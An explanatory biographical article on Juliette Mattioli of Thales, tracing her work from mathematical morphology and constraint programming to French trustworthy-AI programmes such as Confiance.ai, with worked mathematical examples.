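# Juliette Mattioli: the career and work of a senior AI expert at Thales

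## From teaching mathematics to a doctorate in image analysis, 1982–1993

Juliette Mattioli is a French applied mathematician and a senior expert in artificial intelligence at Thales, a French defence and electronics company. She has worked there since the early 1990s, when it was called Thomson-CSF; it became Thales in 2000. Thales' page about her, *Juliette Mattioli*, gives her title as vice-president for artificial intelligence and describes her task as getting AI into industrial use in critical systems.

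A critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Machine learning is AI in which an algorithm adjusts a program until it fits examples that engineers supply. Symbolic AI reasons with rules, logic and knowledge that people have written down. Mattioli's later career involves both kinds of AI, which she came to from geometry.

She started as a high-school mathematics teacher in 1982. According to Team Digitale's *Juliette Mattioli* (2017), a biography from the Italian government's digital office, she taught for ten years and joined Thomson-CSF's research team as a research engineer in 1993. That year she also received a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Paris IX Dauphine, and by October she was in charge of a target-detection study for the French defence ministry. ActuIA's *Juliette Mattioli*, a profile from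 a French AI news outlet, states that she entered industry in 1990 to prepare her thesis at Thomson-CSF's research laboratory, but also dates the engineer's post to 1993.

So the two dates probably mark the start of the doctoral work and the start of the job. The ten years of teaching fit less well, since they would run to about 1992 and overlap with the thesis. Perhaps she kept teaching while she wrote it, or "ten" is a round number. An article she published in 1992 gives the earlier date some support outside the biographies. It cites her 1991 internal report on the skeleton and erosion of planar shapes, which is the subject of the thesis. The citation shows that she was doing the research by then, but it doesn't show where, because it gives a report number and no institution.

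Thales's biography credits her with a master's degree in pure mathematics and then with "a thesis in mathematics applied to AI and a doctorate in philosophy", as though the last two were separate. This looks like a translation error, made by taking "doctor of philosophy" literally when it is the full name of a PhD in any subject. Neither of the other two biographies mentions a philosophy doctorate, so she probably holds a single doctorate, in applied mathematics. None of the three names her supervisor.

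### Eroding a shape

The thesis is titled *Problèmes inverses et relations différentielles en morphologie mathématique* ("Inverse problems and differential relations in mathematical morphology"). Mathematical morphology is a theory of image analysis that studies shapes by probing them with a small test shape. *Geometric Morphology of Granular Materials* dates the theory to 1964. Georges Matheron was then investigating how the geometry of porous media relates to their permeability, Jean Serra was trying to predict how iron ores would behave in milling, and both needed a way to quantify a material's appearance.

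The theory's two basic operations are easiest to grasp as questions, which is how Najman (2006), in *Morphologie mathématique, systèmes dynamiques et applications au traitement des images*, introduces them. Dilation asks whether the test shape, placed at a given point, touches the set under study. Erosion asks whether it fits inside. In symbols, if X is the set, B the test shape and Bₓ the test shape moved to the point x, then the erosion of X by B is

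X ⊖ B = {x : Bₓ ⊆ X}.

If the test shape is a disc of radius r, erosion keeps exactly the points of X that are at least r away from everything outside X. This removes a layer of thickness r all the way round. Thin necks break, and if r is large enough, nothing remains. The eroded shape need not resemble the original. A rectangle that is not a square changes its proportions. For example, when r is 1, a 6-by-4 rectangle becomes 4 by 2. A triangle, however, erodes to a smaller triangle with the same angles, as *Sets resilient to erosion* (2011) points out.

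Mattioli and Schmitt (1992), in *Inverse problems for granulometries by erosion*, attached a curve to this process. (Michel Schmitt, her co-author, was her main collaborator in these years.) For each radius r, they measured the area that is left after erosion by a disc of that radius:

Ψ(r) = area of (X ⊖ rB), where B is the disc of radius 1.

They called this the erosion curve and noted its likeness to granulometry, the measurement of grain sizes by passing a material through a series of sieves and recording how much each one holds back. Ψ(0) is the area of the shape, and the radius at which the curve reaches zero is that of the largest disc that fits inside. If the outline is smooth, the slope of the curve at r = 0 is minus the perimeter, because a very thin strip removed from the edge has an area equal to its thickness times the length of the edge.

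A strip with rounded ends makes a good example. Let its centreline have length L and let its half-width be R, so that it consists of a rectangle measuring L by 2R with a half-disc of radius R at either end. Erosion by r leaves a strip with the same centreline and half-width R − r. For r up to R, therefore,

Ψ(r) = 2L(R − r) + π(R − r)².

With L = 10 and R = 2, the area is about 52.6 at r = 0 and about 23.1 at r = 1, and it falls to 0 at r = 2.

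### Shapes that share a curve

Computing Ψ from a shape is routine. The inverse problem is to find every shape Y with the same erosion curve as a given shape X. If X were the only such shape, the curve would identify it uniquely.

It isn't, and the strip already shows why. Bend it gently, so that its centreline is still 10 long but now follows an arc of a circle of radius 10. The rectangular middle becomes a slice of a ring, one radian wide, between the radii 8 and 12. Its area is ½(12² − 8²) = 40, which is what the 10-by-4 rectangle had. Erode by 1 and the slice runs from radius 9 to radius 11, with area ½(11² − 9²) = 20, again the same as for the straight strip. On the outside of the bend the strip gains precisely the area that it loses on the inside. The rounded ends do not change at all. The bent strip thus gives 52.6, 23.1 and 0, and it agrees with the straight one at every radius in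 between, so nobody could tell the two apart from the curve alone. (The bend does have to be gentle. If the centreline turned more tightly than the half-width, or the strip ran into itself, the sums would no longer work.)

To say this for shapes in general, one needs the skeleton. A shape's skeleton is made up of the centres of all the discs that fit inside the shape and don't lie within a larger disc that also fits. The skeleton of the strip is its centreline, and the skeleton of a triangle is three segments that run from the corners to the centre of the inscribed circle. Morphologists call the distance from each point of the skeleton to the boundary the quench function, q. The skeleton and q together determine the shape, since one can recover it by redrawing the discs.

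Mattioli and Schmitt showed that, under some regularity conditions, the erosion curve Ψ is an integral of the quench function along the skeleton. They used this to prove that bending the arcs of the skeleton leaves Ψ unchanged. They said that the curve quantifies "soft" shapes, since a figure with flexible limbs keeps the same curve as the limbs bend, provided that their lengths and thicknesses stay the same.

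Shapes that are not related by bending can also share the same curve. If the largest disc inside a triangle has radius ρ, erosion by r scales the triangle by the factor 1 − r/ρ, so an area A becomes A(1 − r/ρ)². The triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 has area 6 and ρ = 1, so Ψ(r) = 6(1 − r)². An isosceles triangle with sides of about 4.65, 4.65 and 2.69 has the same area and ρ, and therefore the same curve. But the arms of the two skeletons have different lengths, so bending cannot turn one into the other. A full answer to the inverse problem has to cover such cases too. The 1992 article supplies "infinitesimal generators", elementary and vanishingly small changes of shape from which one can rebuild the entire family of shapes that share a given curve.

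Some information about the skeleton does survive in the curve, and it sits in the second derivative, Ψ″. Mattioli and Schmitt proved that in the generic case (that is, leaving aside exceptional coincidences) Ψ″ can behave in five ways, and that each of them corresponds to one situation on the skeleton:

| Point on the skeleton | Quench function q there |
|---|---|
| Simple point, in the middle of an arc | local minimum |
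| Simple point | local maximum |
| Simple point | neither |
| Multiple point, where arcs meet | local maximum |
| Multiple point | not a local maximum |

A shape with a waist illustrates the first row. Suppose its half-width near the waist is q = 1 + s²/4, where s is the distance along the skeleton from the narrowest point. The eroded shape stays connected until r reaches 1. Just beyond that it splits in two, and the part of the skeleton where q is less than r disappears. The length lost is 4√(r − 1), which is already 0.4 at r = 1.01 but doesn't reach 0.8 until r = 1.04. The rate of loss is infinite at the moment of the split, the perimeter of what remains drops just as steeply, and Ψ″ grows without bound as r approaches 1 from above.

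The triangle shows the milder effect in the fourth row. Its three arms meet where q is largest, and for the 3-4-5 triangle Ψ″ is 12 up to r = 1 and 0 after that, which is a finite drop. There is no sixth row for a meeting point where q is a local minimum, because such a point cannot exist. Along an arm leaving a meeting point, q can increase only if the two places where the disc touches the boundary on either side of that arm are more than half a turn apart, and a circle has room for at most one such gap.

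The strip is a special case. Its half-width is constant, so the whole centreline vanishes at the same instant and even the first derivative of Ψ jumps. A real outline varies slightly in width, so the change would be less abrupt. For such outlines, the curve records the radius at which a neck breaks or a junction disappears, but not the direction of the limbs.

### Two notes for the Academy of Sciences

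In 1993 Mattioli published two short notes in the *Comptes rendus*, the journal of the French Academy of Sciences, which correspond to the two halves of her thesis title. *Shape-discrimination in mathematical morphology* (Mattioli and Schmitt, 1993) addresses the inverse problem. This four-page note restates the results on bending and on the second derivative for shapes in one piece with no holes. It offers only "some answers" to the question of which shapes share a curve.

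Mattioli's single-author note, *Differential relationships of operations in mathematical morphology* (1993), covers the other half of the title, differential relations. It treats the radius r as time. As r grows, the eroded or dilated shape moves, and the succession of shapes forms what morphologists call a tube. Describing that motion with a differential equation is difficult because ordinary calculus differentiates numbers and vectors, not shapes, and because shapes have corners, where the boundary has no single direction. Mattioli therefore used set-valued analysis, in which the value of a function may be a whole set, and methods for functions that are not smooth. With these she established differential relations that govern both the tubes and the curves measured from them. The simplest such relation is that the slope of Ψ is minus the perimeter, which holds when the outline is smooth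 enough.

After the doctorate, she continued this line of work with two colleagues, Luc Doyen and Laurent Najman. According to Najman's summary, their joint 1995 paper proved that dilation pushes a shape outwards at right angles to its boundary, without assuming that the shape is smooth. The result is intuitive, and easy to justify for smooth shapes. At a corner, where there is no unique perpendicular, a cone of outward directions takes its place. Another joint paper, in 1996, connected the same operations with dynamical systems whose next step is not fully determined. The set of points that such a system can reach from a starting set within a fixed time is a dilation of that set, in the algebraic sense.

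### The thesis as pattern recognition

This sounds little like the thesis that the biographies describe. Team Digitale says it was "mainly dedicated to the design of an image pattern matching system" that used mathematical morphology and neural networks, machine-learning models that loosely imitate networks of nerve cells. ActuIA calls it a thesis in pattern recognition by morphology and neural networks, and Thales describes it as mathematics applied to AI. But the thesis title and the abstracts of the 1992 article and the two notes do not mention neural networks.

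The two descriptions are compatible, and one detail suggests how they may fit together. Team Digitale specifies that the system relied on shape transformations that do not vary with translation, rotation or scale. The erosion curve already meets the first two requirements. Moving the shape does not change the areas, and neither does turning it, because a disc is the same in every direction. To meet the third, the curve must be normalised. Doubling the strip in every dimension gives areas of about 210.3, 92.6 and 0 at radii 0, 2 and 4, which are four times the old values at twice the old radii. Dividing the areas by the initial area and the radii by the largest radius therefore makes the two curves coincide. The normalised curve is a short list of numbers, which is a convenient input for a neural network.

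On that reading, solving the inverse problem has a practical use, because it would show which objects the recogniser must confuse. A system that used only the erosion curve could not tell a straight strip from a bent one. That would be an advantage if the strips were the same flexible object in two positions, but a defect if they were different objects. This account of how the parts of the thesis relate is conjecture. The mathematics was published in refereed journals at the time, but the evidence for the neural networks comes from biographies published decades later, when AI was in her job title. The network probably did exist, since a company laboratory hosted the work and presumably wanted something it could use. But "mainly" is harder to accept, at least as a description of what she published.

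### The book with Schmitt

Schmitt and Mattioli's book *Morphologie mathématique* almost certainly appeared in 1994, the date given by both Najman and the catalogue of the French defence ministry's digital libraries. The catalogue lists it as number 11 in a series on logic, mathematics and computing from the Paris publisher Masson. Team Digitale dates the book to 1993 and also treats it as the outcome of the thesis.

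The book covered ground outside Mattioli's doctoral research and had at least one other contributor. Najman wrote the seventh chapter with Schmitt, on the watershed, a method that treats the brightness of an image as the height of a landscape and divides the image along the ridges between its basins. He lists Schmitt and Mattioli as the book's editors. The catalogue names them as authors, and they may well have written most of it.

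## Industrial research and promotion at Thales, 1993–2017

Mattioli was a research engineer until 2001, when she became head of research laboratories. She moved to Thales's technical directorate in 2010, became a senior expert in 2012 and took the title of senior expert in AI in 2017. These dates come from Team Digitale. ActuIA also gives 1993 and 2010 but does not date the other steps.

### Targets without a description

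Her first assignment, from October 1993 to January 1996, was the study for the French defence ministry. Its purpose was to provide algorithms that detect "non-cooperative" targets, which do nothing to identify themselves (an aircraft with its transponder switched off, for instance). The algorithms had to work without prior knowledge, so they could not compare the image with stored pictures of targets. According to Team Digitale, the approach coupled the operators of mathematical morphology with (max,+) algebra.

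This algebra is ordinary arithmetic with two substitutions. The maximum replaces addition, and addition replaces multiplication, so 2 "plus" 3 is 3 and 2 "times" 3 is 5. It suits morphology because most images have shades of grey. If f(x) is the brightness of the image at the point x, and g is a test shape that also has a height at each point, the dilation of f by g is

max over y of [f(x − y) + g(y)].

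Replacing the maximum in dilation with a sum, and the addition with a product, gives convolution, the standard operation for filtering a signal. Dilation is therefore a kind of filtering in max-plus arithmetic. Erosion is similar, but uses a minimum and a subtraction.

Such operations can find an object that nobody has described. For example, the brightness along one line of an image might be 3, 4, 5, 12, 7, 8, 8, with a background that gets brighter from left to right and a small object on the fourth pixel. Erosion replaces each value with the lowest among itself and its immediate neighbours, which gives 3, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8. Dilation then takes the highest value in the same way, which gives 3, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8. Subtracting this result from the original line removes the sloping background and leaves 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0. The procedure requires only that the object be bright and less than three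 pixels wide.

Morphologists call this operation a top-hat. CSAuthors, a database of computer science publications, lists a 1996 conference paper by Mattioli on analysing textures with "structural opening and top-hat", so she was using it at about the time the study ended. It is unclear whether the ministry's algorithms relied on it. Team Digitale calls the approach innovative but gives no detection rates, so it's hard to say how good the algorithms were.

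### Fitting a program onto many processors

By 1997 Mattioli was working on the machines that run such algorithms. Digital signal processing has to handle large arrays of data as fast as they arrive, which takes many processors working in parallel. Someone must decide which processor does each piece of work, and when. *Automatic Data Mapping of Signal Processing Applications*, which Mattioli wrote with Ancourt, Barthou and others, describes how to automate this decision for machines in which each processor has its own memory. The seven co-authors came from Thomson-CSF's research laboratory and the École des Mines, a Paris engineering school. They pointed out that a signal-processing application contains several thousand tasks, so a coarse division of the work would not be enough.

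They used constraint programming. The programmer states the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver looks for values that meet them all. Much of the method's power comes from propagation, in which the solver uses each condition to rule out values that cannot work before trying any.

For example, three tasks might have to run on two processors and finish by time 5. Task A lasts 2 units of time and B lasts 3. Task C lasts 2 and needs the results of both. Sending a result from one processor to the other takes 1 unit. C must start by 3 to finish on time, and it cannot start earlier because B takes 3 units. B therefore starts at 0 and C at 3. That leaves no time to send B's result, so C must run on B's processor. B occupies that processor until 3, so A must run on the other one, starting at 0 for its result to arrive in time. The solver has found the whole schedule without guessing. With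 thousands of tasks it will sometimes have to guess, but each guess leads to more deductions like these.

For a representative application called Panoramic Analysis, the technique found a mapping equivalent to the one engineers had made by hand, so it saved labour but did not make the finished program faster. *A Constraint Optimization Framework for Mapping a Digital Signal Processing Application* (2001) returned to the problem as one of optimization, where the aim is to find the best mapping rather than any that works. Mattioli wrote the paper with Nicolas Museux, Jean Jourdan, Pierre Savéant and Simon de Givry. Her name comes first in a list that is not alphabetical, which usually indicates the main contributor.

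### A solver that can be interrupted

In 2001 Mattioli became head of laboratories at Thales Research & Technology, the group's research organisation. According to Team Digitale, the laboratories worked on AI decision support, operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), and "semantic fusion and mining". Constraint programming remained a large part of the work. *The THALES constraint programming framework for hard and soft real-time applications*, a position paper by De Givry, Jeannin, Mattioli and three others, describes the technology the company had been developing since 1997 for its operational systems.

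A solver on board a vehicle or inside a weapon system may have to answer within a fixed period, but an ordinary solver runs for an unpredictable time until it has finished. The team's solver, Eclair, used an operating system alarm to enforce the deadline. When the alarm interrupted the search, Eclair restored its data to a coherent state and returned either a valid solution or a partial one, with some variables still undecided. It also reserved the memory for its constraints in advance so that it could not run out during the search. The team added a language on top of the solver for writing search methods that take the available time into account.

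*Claire/Eclair*, by Museux, Jeannin and colleagues (2003), presented the whole system as an environment for modelling and solving combinatorial problems in embedded applications, meaning software built into larger equipment. The other authors were Savéant, Fabien Le Huédé, François-Xavier Josset and Mattioli, whose name comes last, where the head of a laboratory often appears. Claire is a programming language that came from outside Thales. Its creator, Caseau (2014), described it in *Le langage de programmation CLAIRE* as executable pseudo-code, simple enough to read like a sketch of an algorithm, which translates into C++ and runs about as fast. It can store versions of the data while a program explores a tree of possibilities, which helps a solver undo its guesses. Caseau listed Thales and a laboratory of the construction group Bouygues among the users of Claire for optimization between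 1994 and 2004.

### Viability as a constraint

At the same conference, held in Amiens in June 2003, Mattioli presented a paper with Konstantin Artiouchine that connected constraint programming to the mathematics of her thesis years. *Noyau de viabilité* proposed the viability kernel as a constraint for modelling systems that change over time. The kernel is the set of states from which a system can stay within given limits indefinitely.

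For example, a vehicle approaching a wall moves forward at each step by its speed, v, and can then reduce its speed by 1. From speed 3, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 units to stop. If it is 5 units from the wall at that speed, a check of its present position would find nothing wrong, but it cannot avoid a collision. The kernel contains exactly the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v(v + 1)/2.

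The kernel is presumably useful to a solver because it lets the solver reject a doomed state at once, without trying every possible sequence of manoeuvres from that state. But the kernel has to be computed first, which is easy for one vehicle and a wall but difficult when the state has many dimensions.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory, and Mattioli belonged to the "viability group" around him. So did Luc Doyen, her co-author on the morphology of moving shapes. The two subjects are related, since both deal with sets of states and how they evolve.

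### The K King Problem

Aircraft on approach are a good case for this kind of reasoning because they cannot stop and wait. Many converge on one runway, and each must stay far enough behind the one ahead to avoid its wake. Allignol, Barnier and colleagues (2012) reported in their survey, *Constraint programming for air traffic management*, that 38% of European flights were delayed in 2009, by 28 minutes on average, and that airport congestion was the cause for 18% of the delayed flights.

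Artiouchine and Mattioli studied the problem with Philippe Baptiste of the École Polytechnique, where Artiouchine also had a post. *On Modeling A Dynamic Hybrid System with Constraints*, an early version of this work, defines the full task as finding the order in which the aircraft land and the exact path of each, so that the last one lands as early as possible. Each path must be flyable, and the aircraft must stay far enough apart. The system is "hybrid" because it mixes continuous motion with discrete choices, such as which aircraft lands first.

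The published article, *The K King Problem, an Abstract Model for Computing Aircraft Landing Trajectories* (Artiouchine, Baptiste and Mattioli, 2008), replaced this with "a dramatic simplification", in the words of its abstract. The airspace becomes a chessboard and time advances in moves. Each of the K aircraft is a king, which can move to any neighbouring square, including diagonally. One square is the runway. A king that reaches it has landed and leaves the board, and the aim is to empty the board as soon as possible.

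Write pᵢ(t) for the square of king i after t moves, Tᵢ for the move on which it lands, and D for the number of king's moves between two squares. The model then comes down to four statements:

- D(pᵢ(t), pᵢ(t + 1)) ≤ 1, which stands for the limits on how an aircraft can manoeuvre.
- D(pᵢ(t), pⱼ(t)) ≥ d for any two kings still on the board, which keeps the aircraft apart.
- pᵢ(Tᵢ) is the runway square.
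- The largest of the Tᵢ should be as small as possible.

In chess, two kings may never stand on neighbouring squares, which corresponds to d = 2. When one king lands, every other king is therefore at least two squares from the runway, so the next landing comes at least two moves later. Fourteen kings need at least 26 moves between the first landing and the last. On each move, a king in the open has eight neighbouring squares available, so 14 kings have up to 8¹⁴, or about 4.4 trillion, combined moves, which is too many to try them all.

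To address this, the paper uses several global constraints, each of which applies to many variables at once. One kind, the inter-distance constraint, requires every pair of values in a group to differ by at least a given amount. Suppose that three kings are 2, 2 and 3 moves from the runway, that landings must be two moves apart, and that the solver is testing whether all three can land by move 5. Any two of the kings can land in time, so checking them in pairs reveals no contradiction. But three landings spaced two moves apart span 4 moves, and there are only 3 moves between move 2, the earliest possible landing, and move 5. A solver that checks all three together detects the contradiction immediately and can go on to test move 6.

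Artiouchine and Baptiste had worked on this constraint before, and the article cites their earlier paper. The algorithm from that work gives tighter bounds than general scheduling methods, and its running time grows at most with the cube of the number of variables. The article also cites work on singleton arc consistency, a more laborious technique in which the solver provisionally gives one variable a value, works out the consequences, and deletes the value if they contradict each other. Stronger deductions of this sort leave less to search but take longer at every step, and it is rarely obvious in advance whether they will save time overall. The authors tested several propagation algorithms.

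They solved instances ranging from 6 aircraft on a 5-by-5 board to 14 on a 7-by-7 board, as Allignol and colleagues report. These numbers are small, but the larger board is crowded, since it has room for only 16 kings if no two may be neighbours. The authors themselves claimed only that small instances were solvable "in reasonable time". For larger ones, they planned to have the solver record failed combinations so that it would not repeat them.

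In a related method, Artiouchine, Baptiste and Christoph Dürr, working without Mattioli, computed each aircraft's possible landing times beforehand, allowing for speed changes and holding patterns, and used a solver to choose among them. This method handled up to 90 aircraft within a few seconds. It solved a scheduling problem in which the aircraft compete for the runway and their paths have already been computed. In the K King Problem, the aircraft also compete for space at every moment on the way to the runway, which makes 14 aircraft difficult to handle. Both methods were limited to a single runway.

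The model was not an air traffic control system, and Allignol and colleagues described most of the research in their survey as a way to investigate new approaches, not as something ready for deployment. Quer, at another institution, took up the model six years later, which is better evidence of its value than the size of the boards. *Model checking evaluation of airplane landing trajectories* (Quer, 2014) extended the puzzle to three dimensions, to aircraft with different speeds and separation distances, and to restricted airspace. Quer solved it with techniques that engineers use to verify hardware and software, and handled larger cases by splitting the problem up plane by plane, although the solutions might then no longer be the best.

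### Crises and scattered information

Mattioli's other main subject in the 2000s was decision support for people who have to coordinate. CSAuthors lists a 2007 paper whose French title translates as "Multilateral and multidimensional negotiation of cooperative agents: application to crisis management". Agents here are programs that each represent one party. Their negotiation is multilateral if it involves more than two agents and multidimensional if it covers several issues at once.

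The second feature matters because it allows exchanges that benefit both sides. Suppose a medical service and a fire brigade both want the only helicopter, and each wants its own road cleared first. The medical service values the helicopter at 8 and having its road cleared first at 2, while the fire brigade values them at 3 and 7. If they toss a coin for each, both can expect 5. If they bargain over the two together, the medical service takes the helicopter and the fire brigade gets its road cleared first, which gives them 8 and 7. With a dozen organisations and many more resources, such exchanges become hard to spot, and a program could help find them.

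"An interoperable reconstruction and recovery decision support tool for complex crises situations" appeared as a conference paper in 2012. Recovery is the phase after the emergency, when authorities decide what to repair first, and an interoperable tool can exchange data with other organisations' systems. The publication record doesn't establish whether emergency services ever used the tool.

Such tools depend on information fusion, which combines reports from different sources into one picture. Mattioli published at the International Conference on Information Fusion in 2006, 2007 and 2013. Semantic fusion, one of the subjects of her laboratories, combines statements instead of raw measurements. For example, one witness may report a lorry by the bridge and another a vehicle on the north bank, and the system must decide whether they saw the same thing. The 2013 paper applied "multi-granular"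 fusion, which works across different levels of detail, to data from social networks. Several of her other papers from 2011 to 2014 were also about social networks, mostly as a way for a company to keep track of what its employees know.

### Strategy manager and senior expert

By then she had left the laboratories. From 2010 she was strategy and innovation manager in the technical directorate. She became the group's senior expert in "Optimization, Decision and Information Fusion including data analytics" in 2012 and its senior expert in AI in 2017. None of the biographies defines the grade of senior expert. ActuIA's account of her work since 2010 comes closest to a job description. It says she helps define research and innovation strategy for algorithms, especially those for understanding, reasoning and decision support, and works on the engineering needed to get AI into products sooner.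 The role sounds like that of a technical authority who advises across the company and has less direct responsibility for a research team. CSAuthors lists no publications by her from 2015 to 2017, which would fit such a change, but the database is incomplete and omits her two notes of 1993.

Mattioli's new title in 2017 probably marked a smaller change than it seems to. Constraint solvers, negotiating agents and semantic fusion were already recognised branches of AI, most of them symbolic. She had been working on them for up to twenty years when the success of machine learning made companies want to use the name "AI".

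Both Team Digitale and Thales's speakers' bureau credit her with seven patents. The Thales page is the later of the two, since it mentions a 2019 appointment, so either she filed no more patents in between or one text copied the figure from the other. Thales says she "filed" the patents, so it is unclear how many were granted. Both pages also state that she led projects under FP6, FP7 and H2020, the European Union's research programmes for 2002–2006, 2007–2013 and 2014–2020. Neither gives a patent number or names a project.

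## Roles in French AI programmes and present responsibilities

In 2017, Thales made Mattioli its senior expert in AI, and she began to sit on public bodies that advised on AI policy. Most of these roles were short, and the biographies list them without describing what she did. But she has been president of an AI hub in the Paris region since 2019.

### Advising governments, 2017–2018

Thales's speakers' bureau lists her as a member of the "#FranceIA mission". This was the French government's first attempt at a national AI strategy. According to *Anticiper les impacts économiques et sociaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, a report by the state advisory bodies France Stratégie and CNNum, the mission's working groups had two months to set out the main directions, and the government presented the result on 21 March 2017. The technology analyst Olivier Ezratty wrote in *Les hauts et les bas du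 plan France intelligence artificielle* that 559 people were consulted or involved and that their reports totalled 350 pages.

There were ten groups, on subjects from basic research and training to finance, self-driving vehicles and national security. In France IA's *Rapport de synthèse France Intelligence Artificielle*, the research group proposed that the state award 40 grants a year to established researchers, worth at least €1 million each, and 30 to younger ones, worth at least €500,000 each. The total would be at least €55 million a year for ten years. The group listed constraint satisfaction, which Mattioli had worked on since the 1990s, among the eleven main fields of AI, and called for research on combining symbolic and numerical methods. It also noted that France's large industrial companies did little basic research in AI, so a researcher from Thales would have been a useful recruit.

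None of the biographies specifies which group she joined. With so many participants, a "member" might have drafted a chapter or just attended a few meetings. The strategy did not last long. A year later the mathematician Cédric Villani, whom Ezratty names among the leading figures of #FranceIA, delivered the report that became the basis of the national plan.

Her part in the G7 innovators' conference is better documented, because the host government published the list of participants. Team Digitale's *I-7 Innovators' Strategic Advisory Board on People-Centered Innovation* describes the group as an experiment by the Italian presidency of the G7. Each member country and the European Union chose its own experts, 37 in all. France sent Mattioli, David Sadek of the Institut Mines-Télécom, and Rand Hindi, Milie Taing and Claudio Vandi from the start-up and innovation world. The group met near Turin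 on 25 September 2017 and divided into sessions on AI, big data and the future of work.

Thales's speakers' bureau says her contribution was on AI, so she presumably attended the first session, which discussed how AI could help governments make better decisions and deliver services. The conference produced a chair's summary on education, technology, ethics and jobs. The G7 "takes note" of it, which is diplomatic wording that carries no commitment.

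The third body was regional. On 15 October 2018 the Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, announced an AI plan called "IA 2021", with 15 measures and a budget of €20 million over several years. The region wanted to get small and medium-sized companies using AI, attract AI businesses and researchers, and train people. ActuIA dates the plan's actual launch to October 2019. It describes the first measure, Pack IA, as three months of tailored help for a company developing an AI product, with the region paying up to half the cost. A competition for start-ups awarded its first winners between €150,000 and €700,000 each in convertible bonds.

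Ezratty (2018), in *Le plan IA de la Région Ile de France*, liked the competition but thought other parts of the plan premature. He argued that many small companies needed to digitise their business before they tried AI, and that a planned AI high school would teach pupils to use machine-learning tools before they had learned the mathematics. He wrote that the region had consulted Thales, among other organisations, but did not name Mattioli.

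ActuIA's profile of her mentions the plan, as does the biography in Systematic Paris-Region's *Data Science & AI Hub*. The English text of that biography implies that the hub she presides over monitored the plan. This looks like a mistranslation, since the French original, in Systematic Paris-Region's *Hub Data Science & AI*, lists the plan and the hub one after the other. (A separate organisation with a similar name, Hub France IA, helped run Pack IA.) She probably advised on the plan, but there is no sign that she managed any of it.

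### The Grand Défi and Confiance.ai

The "Grand Défi" (grand challenge) on securing and certifying AI-based systems was a larger undertaking, and closer to her work at Thales. France's Innovation Council started it in 2018, in July according to slides from DINSIC, then the state's digital directorate, or at the end of the year according to Systematic. The dates differ perhaps because one source counts from the decision and the other from the launch. The Grand Défi was meant to help companies that had built many AI prototypes but could not put them into critical systems, because nobody knew how to show that the prototypes were safe enough.

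It had three parts. One dealt with standards and regulation, one with evaluating applications, and the third, Confiance.ai, with technology. Morvan (2024), in *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, calls Confiance.ai the largest technological research programme in the national AI strategy. The research institute IRT SystemX coordinated its more than 50 partners, which were industrial companies and research centres. They spent the first year, 2021, reviewing existing methods and tools, then worked on problems that the industrial partners supplied, such as automated landing, object detection for self-driving cars, and predicting when a machine will need maintenance. ActuIA reported that the programme ended in September 2024. The state's France 2030 investment plan and large companies funded it.

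The programme produced over 130 sets of guidelines, 50 software tools and a method covering the whole life of a machine-learning component. These figures come from *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025) by the European Trustworthy AI Association, which inherited the material and now promotes it. The association adds that the partners validated the results on about a dozen industrial cases. That is a respectable number for a research programme, but it does not show how many products now rely on the tools. The programme did not cover generative AI, which became important during its run. Morvan argues that some of the results still apply there, for instance to image generation.

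The association is an international non-profit in Brussels, created in September 2025 after a trial year. It publishes the method and tools as open source, maintains them, and offers training and expert support. By November 2025 more than 30 organisations had joined, from countries including Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada. It also runs public competitions, including one in which a car manufacturer supplied data on weld inspection and the best "trust score" rose from 30 to 85 over more than a thousand submissions. The sponsor chooses what goes into such a score, so this result cannot be compared with trust scores elsewhere. For 2026 the association planned to recruit more members across Europe, add tools contributed by members, and help write standards.

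Thales was a founding member of Confiance.ai and one of six organisations that led the association's trial year, along with Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran and Sopra Steria. Mattioli's role is less clear. Thales's speakers' bureau calls her "strongly involved" in the Grand Défi, and CANSO, an air navigation industry body, repeated the phrase in a 2024 speaker biography, but neither names a post she held. She did not direct the Grand Défi, a job Julien Chiaroni held in early 2022 at the government's investment secretariat. "Strongly involved" most likely refers to technical work, and she published on the engineering of trustworthy AI in these years.

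### The Systematic hub

Since 2019, Mattioli has presided over the data science and AI hub of Systematic Paris-Region, a publicly supported cluster of technology companies and laboratories. The cluster reorganised itself into thematic hubs that year. Her co-president is Abdelhamid Mellouk, a professor at the University of Paris-Est Créteil.

The hub brings together people who might otherwise not meet: researchers with a method, small companies with a product, and large groups with a problem to solve. It organises seminars, helps members form consortia, and endorses projects that apply for public research money. Mattioli's influence is easiest to see in the technical roadmap that the hub publishes.

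Systematic Paris-Region's *Feuille de route 2022* (2022) has eight authors, with Mattioli first. The order follows their positions in the hub, so it doesn't prove that she wrote the most. But parts of the chapter on trustworthy AI read like her earlier research. The chapter divides trustworthiness into five aspects: explainability, correctness and completeness, controllability, robustness, and responsibility. A correct algorithm gives only right answers when it finishes, and a complete one gives an answer for every input. The roadmap cites constraint programming as an approach that is correct by construction, whereas the correctness of neural networks has to be demonstrated. For controllability, it suggests confining an algorithm's inputs, outputs and parameters to a "domain of viability". In an automatic landing system, for example, this could mean blocking any command that would take the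 aircraft to a height and speed from which it could no longer land safely. Mattioli had proposed the viability kernel as a constraint in 2003.

The chapter also distinguishes three audiences for an explanation, and one explanation will rarely serve all three. A developer needs to know how the program works to correct it, a user needs to know what it is for and what it assumes, and an expert investigating an accident needs enough information to reach a finding.

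The roadmap set targets on the technology readiness scale, which NASA devised and which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). Trustworthy AI was to reach level 6, roughly a prototype that works in realistic conditions, by 2027. Hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with physical models or explicit knowledge, was to rise from 3 to 5. The roadmap gave no method for measuring the level of such a broad field, in which different techniques will be at different levels.

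The document is also a piece of advocacy. When the government chose sites for four national AI institutes, it had passed over Saclay, the research district south of Paris where many of the hub's members work. The document called this a mishap and blamed the way the bid had presented the research, not the research itself. It particularly emphasised Confiance.ai, and one of its authors, Patrice Aknin, came from IRT SystemX, which was coordinating Confiance.ai.

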